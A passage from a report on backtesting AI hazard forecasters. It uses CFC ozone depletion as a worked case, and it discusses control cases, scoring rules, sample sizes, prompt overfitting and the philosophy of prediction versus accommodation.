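In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and an ordinary oxygen molecule. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming another oxygen molecule and releasing the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone.

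The cycle stops, at least for a while, when the chlorine reacts with methane and forms hydrogen chloride. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, says that a chlorine atom is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, so it should complete roughly 1,000 cycles first. Another reaction can then release the chlorine from the hydrogen chloride. The chlorine leaves the ozone layer for good only if it drifts down to where rain can wash it out. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules in total, which implies about 100 releases at roughly 1,000 cycles each. Industry was emitting about a million tons of CFCs a year.

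### Which facts did the inference need?

| Fact | In print |
|---|---|
| Industry sells CFCs, which react with almost nothing | From about 1930 |
| Ultraviolet light creates and maintains the ozone layer (Chapman) | 1930 |
| Chlorine and light break down ozone in the laboratory (Norrish and Neville) | 1934 |
| Chlorine monoxide exists and can be studied (Porter) | 1950 |
| Broken CFC molecules release chlorine | Laboratory work from 1965 |
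| Small amounts of nitrogen oxides can destroy ozone in a similar cycle (Crutzen; Johnston) | 1970 and 1971 |
| CFCs have accumulated throughout the lower atmosphere (Lovelock) | 1973 |
| Chlorine monoxide reacts quickly with oxygen atoms | 1973 |

Someone could have connected these facts in about 1950 at the earliest. Porter (1996), in *Chlorine*, recalls how his Cambridge laboratory discovered chlorine monoxide by firing brief flashes of light at a mixture of chlorine and oxygen. Any chlorine in the stratosphere would clearly have upset Chapman's balance, but chemists knew of no source of it there. The reactions interested photochemists but had no obvious practical importance. CFCs, which could have supplied the chlorine, had already been on sale for twenty years. Photochemists knew what chlorine would do to ozone and refrigeration engineers knew that CFCs contained chlorine, but they had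 no reason to read each other's papers.

Porter concludes that nobody could have foreseen the harm and that the manufacturers did all the testing anyone could reasonably have expected. He is surely right about the 1930s, but 1950 is less clear. A chemist who linked CFCs to ozone loss then would have had a respectable hypothesis, but would not have known whether soil, seawater or some unknown process removed CFCs from the air, or how fast the chlorine cycle ran. The chemist would have struggled to justify more than a low probability of harm. Hindsight also makes the link look easier to spot than it was.

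The case that the damage was foreseeable is much stronger from 1971. Paul Crutzen had shown in 1970 how nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone, and in 1971 Harold Johnston applied the same chemistry to the exhaust of supersonic aircraft. Anyone who read Johnston's paper could have asked what other industrial products might carry a catalyst into the stratosphere. CFCs would have been a good answer even without Lovelock's data, because companies made them in large quantities and they were well known to be inert. Under the definition used here, ozone damage from CFCs was foreseeable from about 1971, and from 1973 a chemist could calculate it.

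F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, began by asking what eventually happened to Lovelock's gas. He and Mario Molina, who joined his group in 1973, had no significant experience in atmospheric chemistry. They considered the ways the lower atmosphere normally removes a gas. Visible light breaks up coloured gases, rain dissolves soluble ones, and oxidation destroys nearly all those with bonds between carbon and hydrogen. CFC-11 is colourless, barely soluble and contains no hydrogen, so only ultraviolet light in the stratosphere was left to break it down. Molina and Rowland had submitted their paper by January 1974, about a year after Lovelock's appeared.

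Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already found the chlorine cycle, which they published in 1974. They had the right reactions but were interested in chlorine from volcanoes and the planned space shuttle, which were much smaller sources than CFCs. According to Physics Today, they had presented the cycle at a conference several months before Molina and Rowland finished their work, and Molina and Rowland learned of this only afterwards, from Johnston. Two groups independently reached the same chemistry within a year, which suggests that the inference was not very difficult by 1973. A model with Lovelock's results would therefore have made the connection at most a year before the chemists did, while a model that made it in 1950 would have been more than twenty years ahead of them.

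#### Asking without naming the gas

A backtest could turn Molina and Rowland's procedure into a fair question. The tester would give the model a list of the hundred gases and volatile liquids that industry produced in the largest amounts in 1970, and ask where each one ends up and what it does there. The question doesn't mention ozone or single out CFCs, and the other substances on the list serve as controls. Most of them could be ruled out quickly because light, rain or oxidation removes them. But this screen is imperfect. The solvent methylchloroform contains hydrogen and lasts only about five years in the air, yet governments later had to restrict it too because enough of it reached the stratosphere to damage ozone.

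The list would also show whether an AI model merely repeats experts' worries. *Model Predictions*, a chapter of a 1985 international assessment, lists the threats to ozone in the order scientists had modelled them, with stratospheric aircraft before CFCs. An AI model with a 1972 cutoff that followed the literature's emphasis would have warned about supersonic aircraft. That warning would be hard to score because airlines never flew the large fleets scientists had in mind.

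The threshold for harm also needs care. CFCs would count as harmless under the threshold suggested earlier for fission, which was a device or substance that kills at least 10,000 people in a single event. In 1990 Farman, the scientist who led the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, still hoped in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the episode would end with nobody dead or harmed. But the physical damage was serious. On one day in October 1993, biologically harmful ultraviolet light at a station on the Antarctic Peninsula was 25 percent more intense than on San Diego's worst day that year. A threshold based on lasting changes to the air, water or soil of a whole continent would include such damage without giving away the answer.

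### The estimates rose and then fell

In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The amounts of CFC-11 at each height closely matched what Molina and Rowland had calculated the year before, which left little doubt that CFCs reached the stratosphere and broke down there. Scientists were much less certain how much ozone CFCs would destroy.

The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1976 that if CFC releases continued at the 1973 rate, they would eventually destroy between 2 and 20 percent of stratospheric ozone. Its best estimate was about 7 percent, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*. It expected the loss to begin at around 0.1 percent a year and reach 3.5 percent after fifty years. Three years later, an academy panel more than doubled the estimate of eventual loss, to 16.5 percent, and expected half of it within thirty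 years. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reports that a British government review meanwhile concluded that scientists understood ozone too poorly for such numbers to mean much.

The British doubts soon looked justified. By the early 1980s, a set of models that included CFCs alone predicted a total ozone loss of only 3.3 to 5.5 percent, or 3.6 to 6.3 percent when they included the effect of ozone changes on temperature. The models still predicted a loss of about half the ozone at 40 kilometres, but they now also predicted small gains lower down, where most of the ozone is. The total was the difference between these two opposing effects, so a modest revision to either could change it a great deal.

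Total ozone was also an incomplete measure of the danger. A 1982 report from the National Academies said researchers had focused too much on it and too little on the movement of ozone between heights and latitudes, which could affect the climate.

The falling estimates are a useful check for leakage in a backtest. Between 1979 and 1984, a forecaster without later knowledge should have become less worried about the size of the ozone loss, because the best models of the day were predicting smaller losses. One that knew about the Antarctic hole would probably have become more worried or kept its estimate high.

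None of these percentages can be scored directly, because they were based on continued releases. Four countries restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by the end of the century, and they later brought forward a complete phase-out to 1996 for the major industrial countries. Recombinant DNA presents the same difficulty, but for CFCs, measurements had confirmed the mechanism before most of the precautions took effect.

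### The hole that no model predicted

In May 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. The October average had dropped by more than a third, from 300–320 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. The academy's 1976 estimate implied a worldwide loss of about 1 percent by then. One station's October readings can't be compared directly with a worldwide average, but the Nobel Prize's *Press release* confirms that the loss was far greater than expected from the earlier calculations.

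The earlier models had left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in two compounds that don't attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds traps the air over the pole, and that air cools to about −80°C. Thin clouds form, and the two compounds react on the cloud particles to produce forms of chlorine that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns in spring, it releases a large amount of active chlorine all at once.

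Even then, the two-reaction cycle would have done little damage, because there are few loose oxygen atoms at that height to complete it. Instead, two chlorine monoxide molecules join, and sunlight breaks up the pair and frees both chlorine atoms. This cycle needs no loose oxygen atoms, and each round turns two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules. In late August 1987, an aircraft flew into the polar air and found high levels of chlorine monoxide but nearly normal ozone. By 16 September, about two-thirds of the ozone had gone.

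A very well-read forecaster in 1984 could have said that reactions on clouds might matter, but not whether they would destroy 1 percent of the ozone or most of it. Some of the evidence was already available. Porter and a colleague had described the paired molecule in 1953, when it seemed an unimportant detail. A satellite team had reported sightings of polar stratospheric clouds in 1982. Rowland's sources for the reactions on cloud particles include a paper that he and a colleague presented at a meeting in 1984. But estimating the size of the loss required laboratory measurements at Antarctic temperatures, and the key ones did not appear until 1987, after the hole had given chemists a reason to make them.

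### Combining facts and waiting for data

Recognizing the original CFC hazard was mostly a matter of combining published findings, which were all in print but scattered across journals that different people read. A model that has read every field might do this well, and it could work through a long list of chemicals without needing a special reason to examine each one. Predicting the Antarctic ozone hole required data that did not yet exist. A forecaster who had read every paper published by 1984 still would not have known how fast chlorine compounds react on ice, because no one had measured it.

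The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose case studies could also be used in a backtest, makes a related distinction between uncertainty and ignorance. It gives ozone holes as an example of the unpleasant surprises that come from ignorance, and accepts that some of the damaging consequences in its cases could not have been foreseen. For a backtest, it is more useful to ask whether the missing knowledge did not yet exist or was already published but had not all been read by any one person.

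By this standard, the data needed to foresee fission weapons were missing until the discoveries of early 1939. It would therefore be reasonable for a model to do well on CFCs and poorly on fission before 1939, and suspicious if it did equally well on both.

Sometimes the data exist but nobody has analysed them in the right way. Scientists have measured ozone at Arosa, Switzerland, since 1931, and in 1985 the usual statistics for northern stations showed no significant loss. Rowland and Neil Harris then examined each calendar month at Arosa separately. Ozone varies much more from year to year in late winter than in late summer, so averaging the whole year could hide a change. They found less ozone in several autumn and winter months after 1970 than in the previous four decades. When an international panel checked the northern stations with at least 22 years of records, all 18 had less winter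 ozone in 1976–1986 than in the previous eleven years. A language model limited to published papers would have missed the winter loss, but a system that could also run statistics on the raw measurements might have found it several years earlier.

A forecaster can also be useful before the data arrive by identifying a missing measurement. In 1974, Molina and Rowland acknowledged that their calculations included only reactions between gases and that almost nothing was known about chlorine reacting on particles in the stratosphere. Reactions on particles turned out to help cause the Antarctic ozone hole, which was reported in 1985. If a model with a 1974 cutoff had recommended funding laboratory studies of these reactions first, it would deserve considerable credit, even if its estimate of the ozone loss was wrong.

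## How should answers be scored, and how much can so few cases show?

People remember fission weapons and CFCs because they did great harm, and recombinant DNA because it alarmed leading biologists so much that they stopped some of their own work. Testing only famous cases selects on the outcome and leaves out nearly all the research that never hurt or frightened anyone. On these three cases, a forecaster that warned about everything would catch both real harms, and its only false alarm would be recombinant DNA, which eminent scientists also feared.

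Such a forecaster would be no use to a review board. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 research lines in every 10,000 lead to large-scale harm, and that two forecasters each warn about 45 of those 50. The first also warns about 10 percent of the harmless lines. That makes 995 false alarms, so only about 4 percent of its warnings are right. The second warns about 1 percent of the harmless lines, which makes about 100 false alarms, so 31 percent of its warnings are right. A board could act on the second forecaster's warnings but would soon learn to ignore the first's. Both would probably warn about fission and CFCs, so a test can distinguish them only if it includes control cases.

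### Which control cases would work?

Some controls should be research that frightened people but proved harmless, to test whether a forecaster can avoid being misled by plausible fears. Others should be ordinary research that nobody feared.

Polywater is an example of the first kind. In the early 1960s the Soviet researcher Nikolai Fedyakin condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes and found that some of the liquid was denser than ordinary water. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), a Moscow group led by Boris Deryagin then found that this liquid froze at about −40°F and boiled near 400°F. In June 1969 a team led by Ellis Lippincott, a respected American spectroscopist, reported in *Science* that the liquid's spectrum matched no known substance. They proposed that the water molecules had linked into a polymer.

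That October the physicist Frank Donahoe warned in *Nature* that polywater might be deadly. He feared that it would convert ordinary water on contact and turn the earth into a "reasonable facsimile of Venus", as Time's *Unnatural Water* reported. Lippincott thought the danger was slight. In January 1971 Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs published a spectrum of sweat from his own T-shirt that matched polywater's. Polywater was ordinary water with impurities, as Deryagin conceded two years later.

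A forecaster with a cutoff at the end of October 1969 would have had reasons both to believe in polywater and to doubt it. The *Science* paper was strong evidence from an expert with one of the best instruments in the country. But sceptics had already objected that if polywater were the most stable form of water, any water it touched should change too. The more easily polywater spread, the harder it was to explain why the oceans were still liquid. A careful forecaster might therefore have thought that polywater had a fair chance of existing but almost no chance of destroying the world.

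Two sources also quote Donahoe's warning differently. Distillations quotes Donahoe as calling the polymer "the most dangerous material on earth", but the quotation in Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* has "(potentially)" before that phrase. Comparing a model's probability with Donahoe's would require the original letter.

Two more controls come from physics. During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and so ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the burning region would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, and hundreds of later tests in the open air confirmed that the atmosphere would not ignite. This control is useful because it comes from the same research as the bomb, so a model can't pass by treating all nuclear physics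 as dangerous. But the calculation stayed secret for years, so a model limited to public text from that time would have only older speculation, such as Aston's.

The other fear was about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of themselves. It reached the press in 1999, the year before a new collider started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Physicists who reviewed the risk for the laboratory pointed out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The collider did no harm. ChronoGPT's earliest version has roughly the right cutoff for this case, but it is a weak model.

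All three fears are flawed as controls because, if any of them had come true, nobody would be alive to run the test. A model that infers that someone will grade its answers can therefore say no without using any physics. This is the time-traveller problem again, so a backtest also needs harmless cases in which people would have survived the feared outcome.

Ordinary research lines are easier to find, because a tester can draw them at random from a journal index like the one suggested for fission. Someone would still have to check what became of each one, since a random draw from a 1937 chemistry index might include refrigerants. The tester also needs many of these controls. If a forecaster raises no false alarms on 29 of them, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its false-alarm rate is below about 10 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 299 controls, again with no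 false alarms.

### How often do alarms prove false?

The European Environment Agency's first *Late lessons* volume contained only cases in which people had ignored early warnings. Its editors asked industry for examples of false alarms, where precaution had been needless, but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*).

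They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases qualified.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
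| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks include the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book dismissed as overblown. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with missed warnings and that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution.

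The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox disputed an earlier version of this study in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected that the criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. For example, he said they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. That could explain why the study found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently but remain confident that the true number is small.

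Cox's objection is important for a backtest because people can be exposed to a hazardous substance without any large-scale harm. The definition is also too narrow for judging forecasts. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is not among the four false positives, because no regulator restricted the vaccine. But large studies found no link, so a model that had predicted one would have been wrong.

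If all the unregulated alarms and uncertain cases turned out to be false, 47 of the 88 cases, or 53 percent, would be false alarms. If none did, the figure would be 5 percent. The list includes only cases that somebody had called false alarms, so neither percentage is the false-alarm rate for warnings in general.

A smaller collection avoids some of this trouble. In a book reviewed in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had chosen the cases for a book published in 1977, so later verdicts could not have influenced his choice. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

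Mazur also found that warnings were more often true when they came from normal research at a recognized scientific institution than when they came from government officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage made no difference. A hazard forecaster should have to beat the simple rule of trusting scientists at recognized institutions. But that rule would have failed on recombinant DNA, and also on polywater if Donahoe's letter counts as normal science.

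Swine flu, another of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives, shows that a good forecast can still score badly. In January 1976 a new strain resembling the deadly 1918 virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. Every earlier new strain had been followed by a major epidemic. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population, but no epidemic came, and reports of a rare nerve disease ended the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated.

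A forecaster in March 1976 could reasonably have given a swine flu epidemic a high probability, and would have lost points when none came. The probability should have fallen after British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers and only four developed even minor symptoms. Swine flu was not a line of research, so this case tests only how a forecaster responds to alarm. Including several such cases would be best, because bad luck in one can then balance good luck in another.

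### Which score suits rare harms?

Counting hits gives a forecaster who says 51 percent the same credit as one who says 99. The Brier score avoids this, but it is not very sensitive to differences between small probabilities, which is a problem in a hazard test, where the rare events are what matter. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions that are close to coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, and lower is better.

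The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a harm a probability of 0.1 percent, another gives it 5 percent, and the harm occurs. Their Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.903, which look almost equally bad, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 3.0. The difference of 3.9 is the logarithm of 50, because the second forecaster gave the harm 50 times the probability that the first did.

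With the logarithmic score, a single case can decide a forecaster's overall result. A forecaster who gives a harm zero probability gets an infinite penalty if the tester labels it as having happened, even if the label is wrong. Paleka and colleagues show that when outcomes are sometimes mislabelled, forecasters can score better by avoiding extreme probabilities, even ones they believe.

Calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen, is less helpful here. Suppose exactly one of 100 research lines proves harmful. A forecaster who gives every line 1 percent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the board tell the lines apart. Another gives five lines 10 percent each, including the harmful one, and the rest 0.5 percent. This forecaster looks less well calibrated, since 20 percent of the lines rated at 10 percent proved harmful, but is far more useful. Paleka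 and colleagues, who make the same point using the example of cardinals in a papal election, recommend reporting calibration alongside the Brier and logarithmic scores.

Ranking would best fit this report's definition of "foreseeable", because the definition compares a hazard with similar research. The tester could mix each real hazard with 19 controls from the same year and see where the forecaster ranks it. A forecaster guessing at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking fission first, and a 1 in 400 chance of ranking both fission and CFCs first in their separate lists. So even two cases can be good evidence against guessing. But a model that had learned about Hiroshima in training would also rank fission first, and success on these two hazards would not show how often the model would identify others.

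### How much do three correct answers prove?

Suppose a forecaster gets all three famous cases right by warning about fission and CFCs but not about recombinant DNA. If it answers such cases correctly with probability p, the chance of three correct answers in a row is p³. The usual 95 percent standard rules out only those values of p that make this chance less than 5 percent:

p³ = 0.05, so p = 0.37

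The forecaster might therefore be right only 37 percent of the time. Raising this lower bound to 90 percent would take 29 correct answers in a row, because 0.9^28 is 0.052 and 0.9^29 is 0.047.

A forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time has a 0.729 probability of getting three out of three, and one who is right half the time has a 0.125 probability. Three correct answers out of three therefore favour the better forecaster by 5.8 to 1.

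| Correct answers in a row | Lower bound on the rate of correct answers | Odds favouring a 90% forecaster over a 50% one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 37% | 5.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 74% | 357 to 1 |
| 29 | 90% | About 25 million to 1 |

The three famous cases include only two real harms, so the row for two applies to the real harms alone. Odds of 5.8 to 1 would also not persuade a sceptic. Someone who began by thinking the weaker forecaster was ten times as likely would still give it a probability of about 63 percent.

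A single miss would reverse the result. If a tester marked the answer on recombinant DNA wrong, the odds would become (0.9/0.5)² × (0.1/0.5), or 0.65 to 1, which slightly favours the forecaster who is right half the time.

Small samples have already misled people in this field. Mao compared systems that propose astronomy questions, at first with ten questions from each. Later papers had answered none of the ten that GPT-4.1 wrote on its own, but when the sample grew to 125 questions, they had answered 15 percent. Mao had to revise two of his three conclusions from the smaller sample, and he estimated that confirming his own system's apparent lead would take about 209 questions per system.

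#### Why more questions about the same cases hardly help

A tester could ask 20 questions about each famous case and report 60 results, but the answers would not be independent. A model that understands neutrons, or remembers the bomb, will do well on most of the fission questions. If k cases have m questions each, and r is the correlation between results within a case, the questions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

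k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 3 cases, 20 questions each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers within a case, the effective sample size is 60 / 10.5, or about six. Nobody has measured the correlation for hazard questions, so 0.5 is an assumption. The effective sample size would be 12.5 at a correlation of 0.2 and 3.7 at 0.8.

| Design | Questions asked | Worth this many independent questions (r = 0.5) |
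|---|---|---|
| 3 cases, 4 questions each | 12 | 4.8 |
| 3 cases, 20 questions each | 60 | 5.7 |
| 15 cases, 4 questions each | 60 | 24 |
| 60 cases, 1 question each | 60 | 60 |

At this correlation, even a million questions about three cases would give no more information than six independent questions. Finding new cases is therefore much more productive than writing more questions about the same ones.

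Cases can also depend on each other. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can do well on many questions by betting on one event that affects them all, such as an election. In 1938 that event would have been a world war. A model that treated war as certain would look prescient about every new weapon, even if it didn't understand the physics. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates. The famous cases cover only two periods, because the important dates for recombinant DNA and CFCs are both in the early 1970s.

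### Ways to enlarge the sample

The best way to get more independent cases is to include lesser harms, such as leaded petrol, thalidomide and antibiotic resistance. The second *Late lessons* volume has a case study on leaded petrol (IISD, 2013), and Mazur's book includes thalidomide among its cases (Resources for the Future, *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*).

Leaded petrol, antibiotics and thalidomide would test different kinds of foresight. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several workers died making the petrol additive in the 1920s. The dispute was over whether the small amounts in exhaust would hurt the public. Talkie could be tested on this because leaded petrol had been on sale for seven years by the model's 1930 cutoff, but most of the evidence of widespread harm came much later. In 1940, before doctors were using penicillin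 widely, researchers described a bacterial enzyme that destroys it, so a forecaster could have predicted resistance by combining published facts, as with CFCs. Thalidomide is more like the Antarctic ozone hole, because when the drug went on sale in the 1950s, nobody had done the tests that would have revealed the danger to unborn children.

If a forecaster judged all 31 of Mazur's cases correctly, the lower bound on its rate of correct answers would be 91 percent. But the 18 valid warnings and 13 mistaken ones test different abilities. Catching all 18 valid warnings would put the lower bound on its hit rate at 85 percent, and even with no false alarms on the other 13, its underlying false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 percent.

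Lesser harms are less relevant test cases. Most involve products that are poisonous in ordinary ways, and a model could learn to judge poisons well without being able to recognize a new kind of weapon. Mazur's cases also all drew public attention at the time, so they leave out harms that nobody warned about, such as those of CFCs before 1974.

Using several cutoff dates for each case helps reveal leakage but does little to enlarge the sample. Every date for fission shares the same outcome, so ten dates add far less information than ten new cases. Tests at adjacent dates are especially similar when little was published between them.

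Scoring the four claims separately gets more detail from each case. On polywater, for example, it could distinguish a model that predicted disaster from one that judged the substance real but predicted no danger. But the case would add only one scorable result, because polywater did not exist and the claims about harm would have no answer.

### Who decides what counts as a hit?

Two careful judges can give the same case different labels. In 1959 Americans became alarmed about traces of a weedkiller in cranberries. Resources calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner say the evidence is still uncertain. In a test with only three cases, one such disagreement could change the conclusion.

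Hansen and Tickner's procedure would help, and a backtest could adopt it in advance. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then by national agencies, and searched individual studies only if they found neither. At least two people should then label each outcome without seeing any forecasts, though the low agreement between annotators in Mao's study suggests that they will often differ. Where they do, the tester could report the score under each label, so that readers can see, for example, whether the forecaster looks good only when recombinant DNA counts as a hazard.

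A tester who counts hits must also decide which forecasts count as warnings. A forecast of 5 percent would be alarming for a new refrigerant but reassuring for a plan to release a modified virus. The tester could count a forecast as a warning if it is at least ten times the median forecast for the controls. Ten is arbitrary, so the tester should fix the multiple before seeing any results.

### Tuning until the famous cases come out right

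Even with fair labels, a tester can get a perfect score by trying enough prompts. The first version might miss CFCs, so the tester adds a line about slow effects on the environment. The second version might then warn about recombinant DNA, so the tester asks the model to consider more carefully whether an organism can survive outside the laboratory. Each change sounds sensible, but the tester is writing the answers to the three cases into the prompt.

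If each prompt merely guessed, with an even chance of getting each case right, it would get all three right one time in eight. If the prompts were independent, the chance of at least one perfect score would be 49 percent with five prompts and 93 percent with twenty. Real prompts resemble one another, so the true figures would be somewhat lower. With twenty prompts, the test would need at least nine cases to keep the chance of a lucky perfect score below 5 percent.

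The same thing happens when people compare many models. If 50 models guessed on the three cases, about six would get them all right. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the top-ranked model has probably been lucky as well as good.

A tester can guard against this by developing the prompt on one set of cases, such as half of Mazur's, and running it once on the others. Freezing the questions also helps. Mao's software does this by blocking changes to released questions and requiring any edit to appear as a new version. Testers should also publish every prompt they tried, including the failures.

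None of this fully protects the three famous cases from hindsight, because everyone who designs a hazard test already knows how they ended. Those cases partly shaped both the split into four claims and the advice to look for substances that build up in the environment. It would be safer to use the famous cases for practice and base the reported score on obscure cases that the designers had never studied. Someone else would choose these after the prompt was fixed.

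## What can success on past cases establish about unprecedented science?

Doing well on past hazards would show that a forecaster can make some of the inferences those hazards required. A review board could not use that result alone to estimate how often the forecaster will be right about new kinds of hazards. The board would also have to assume that new hazards resemble old ones in the ways that matter, that the forecaster's right answers came from foresight rather than knowledge of the outcomes, and that the tested model is enough like the one the board would use. The first assumption is the weakest because testing on past cases cannot confirm it.

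### Are new hazards like old ones?

People who learn from a record of past cases usually treat the cases as exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change the probability of the results. The philosopher Colin Howson's urn example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), shows why this helps. The urn holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. If someone draws a ticket many times, puts it back each time, and gets black in 70 percent of the draws, the next ticket has about a 70 percent chance of being black. This works because we know the chance of black is the same on every draw. The record would be much less useful if someone might have swapped the urn.

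Exchangeability would mean that, before the test, a hazard forecaster was as likely to be right about fission and CFCs but wrong about the new hazard as to be wrong about fission but right about the other two. That isn't credible for a present-day model, because its training data includes a great deal about the atomic bomb and nothing about how the new research turned out.

Success on past cases is better evidence about unprecedented science if the model is a vintage one, trained only on text from before those cases, but the passage of time is still a problem. *Mind the Gap* (2021) found that language models got steadily worse at handling text the longer after their training it was written. If ordinary writing changes enough to cause this, science probably does too.

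A board also has to decide which past cases to count, which statisticians call choosing a reference class. Mirror bacteria could be grouped with recombinant *E. coli*, which did no harm, because both are made in a laboratory. They could also be grouped with invasive species, some of which did a lot of harm, because predators and immune systems might not be able to deal with mirror bacteria. Past cases can't show which class is right, because that depends on the biology of mirror bacteria, which is what the board wanted the forecaster to judge.

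A case without precedent might be exchangeable with past hazards that were unprecedented in their day, as fission was in 1938. I find this a fairly persuasive reason to run backtests at all. But the class is tiny, and it contains only hazards that people survived. The world has also changed in response to these hazards. Governments now know that a physics paper can lead to a weapon, and biologists have Asilomar as an example of how to raise an alarm.

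Another answer is to match cases by the reasoning they require. CFCs would then be in a different class from fission, because the danger of CFCs could be worked out by combining published facts, while fission had to wait for new data. A forecaster that succeeded on many cases like CFCs would deserve some trust on a new hazard that could also be worked out from published facts, even if the hazard itself was unprecedented. But a board cannot be sure in advance whether a crucial measurement is missing. It could ask the forecaster to list the facts its estimate depends on and have specialists check whether they have been established, but that would not reveal a missing fact that nobody had thought of.

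A little arithmetic shows how far the record can go. Let s be the share of future hazards that resemble the tested ones, and x the share of the unfamiliar ones that the forecaster would catch. If it caught 90 percent of the hazards in a large, clean test, then the share it will catch in future is

0.9 × s + x × (1 − s)

If s is 60 percent, the result is between 54 and 94 percent, depending on x. Testing more past cases would make the 0.9 more precise, but would not reveal s or x. For a single project that resembles nothing in the test, the range is 0 to 100 percent. Removing all leakage would not help either. Paleka and colleagues treat the difficulty of extrapolating from test scores to real forecasting as a separate problem.

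### Does it matter that the designers know the answers?

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether facts a theory predicted support it more than facts its author already knew. Using a known fact to build a theory is called accommodation. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions served mainly to "impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that someone who proposes a theory before the evidence arrives usually has other good reasons for it, and that any extra support comes from those reasons.

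Patrick Maher's coin example in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) supports the opposite view. In one version, a person watches 99 tosses, reads back the results and predicts that the next will be heads. In the other, a person writes down 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Maher reports that people he asked gave the first person's prediction of heads a probability of about one half and the second's a probability near one. The second person evidently has some reliable method, even if nobody can say what it is.

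Maher thinks chemists reasoned this way about Dmitri Mendeleev, who arranged the 62 known elements in a table in 1871 and described three that nobody had found. Chemists were sceptical until two of the three were discovered, and then they expected the third to be found too. The evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64, so they changed their minds because they had learned that his method worked, not because of the number of elements.

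The same reasoning applies to a hazard forecaster. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that its method is completely reliable and a 99 percent chance that it is guessing, with an even chance of getting each case right. Three correct predictions would then raise the 1 percent to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/8) = 0.075

or 7.5 percent, and ten would raise it to 91 percent. But if the designers adjusted the method until it gave the right answers, a useless method would have passed too. The correct answers would then be no evidence at all, and the probability would stay at 1 percent.

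#### How adjustment spoils the evidence

Several philosophers have tried to explain what goes wrong in accommodation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Lipton's answer is fudging. For example, chemists once believed that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, which fitted the facts but made little sense otherwise. A line that a tester adds to a prompt only because the model missed CFCs can have the same fault. Outsiders can sometimes spot a fudge by reading the prompt, but the person who wrote it may sincerely think it natural.

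John Worrall's answer depends on whether the evidence was used to set an adjustable part of the theory. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculated it from the pattern the light makes after passing through two slits. That pattern can't count as evidence that light is a wave. But if the theory, using that wavelength, correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, that result does support it. Similarly, a tester could use fission to decide how high a probability counts as a warning. Fission would then be no evidence that the forecaster works, but another case judged by the same threshold could be.

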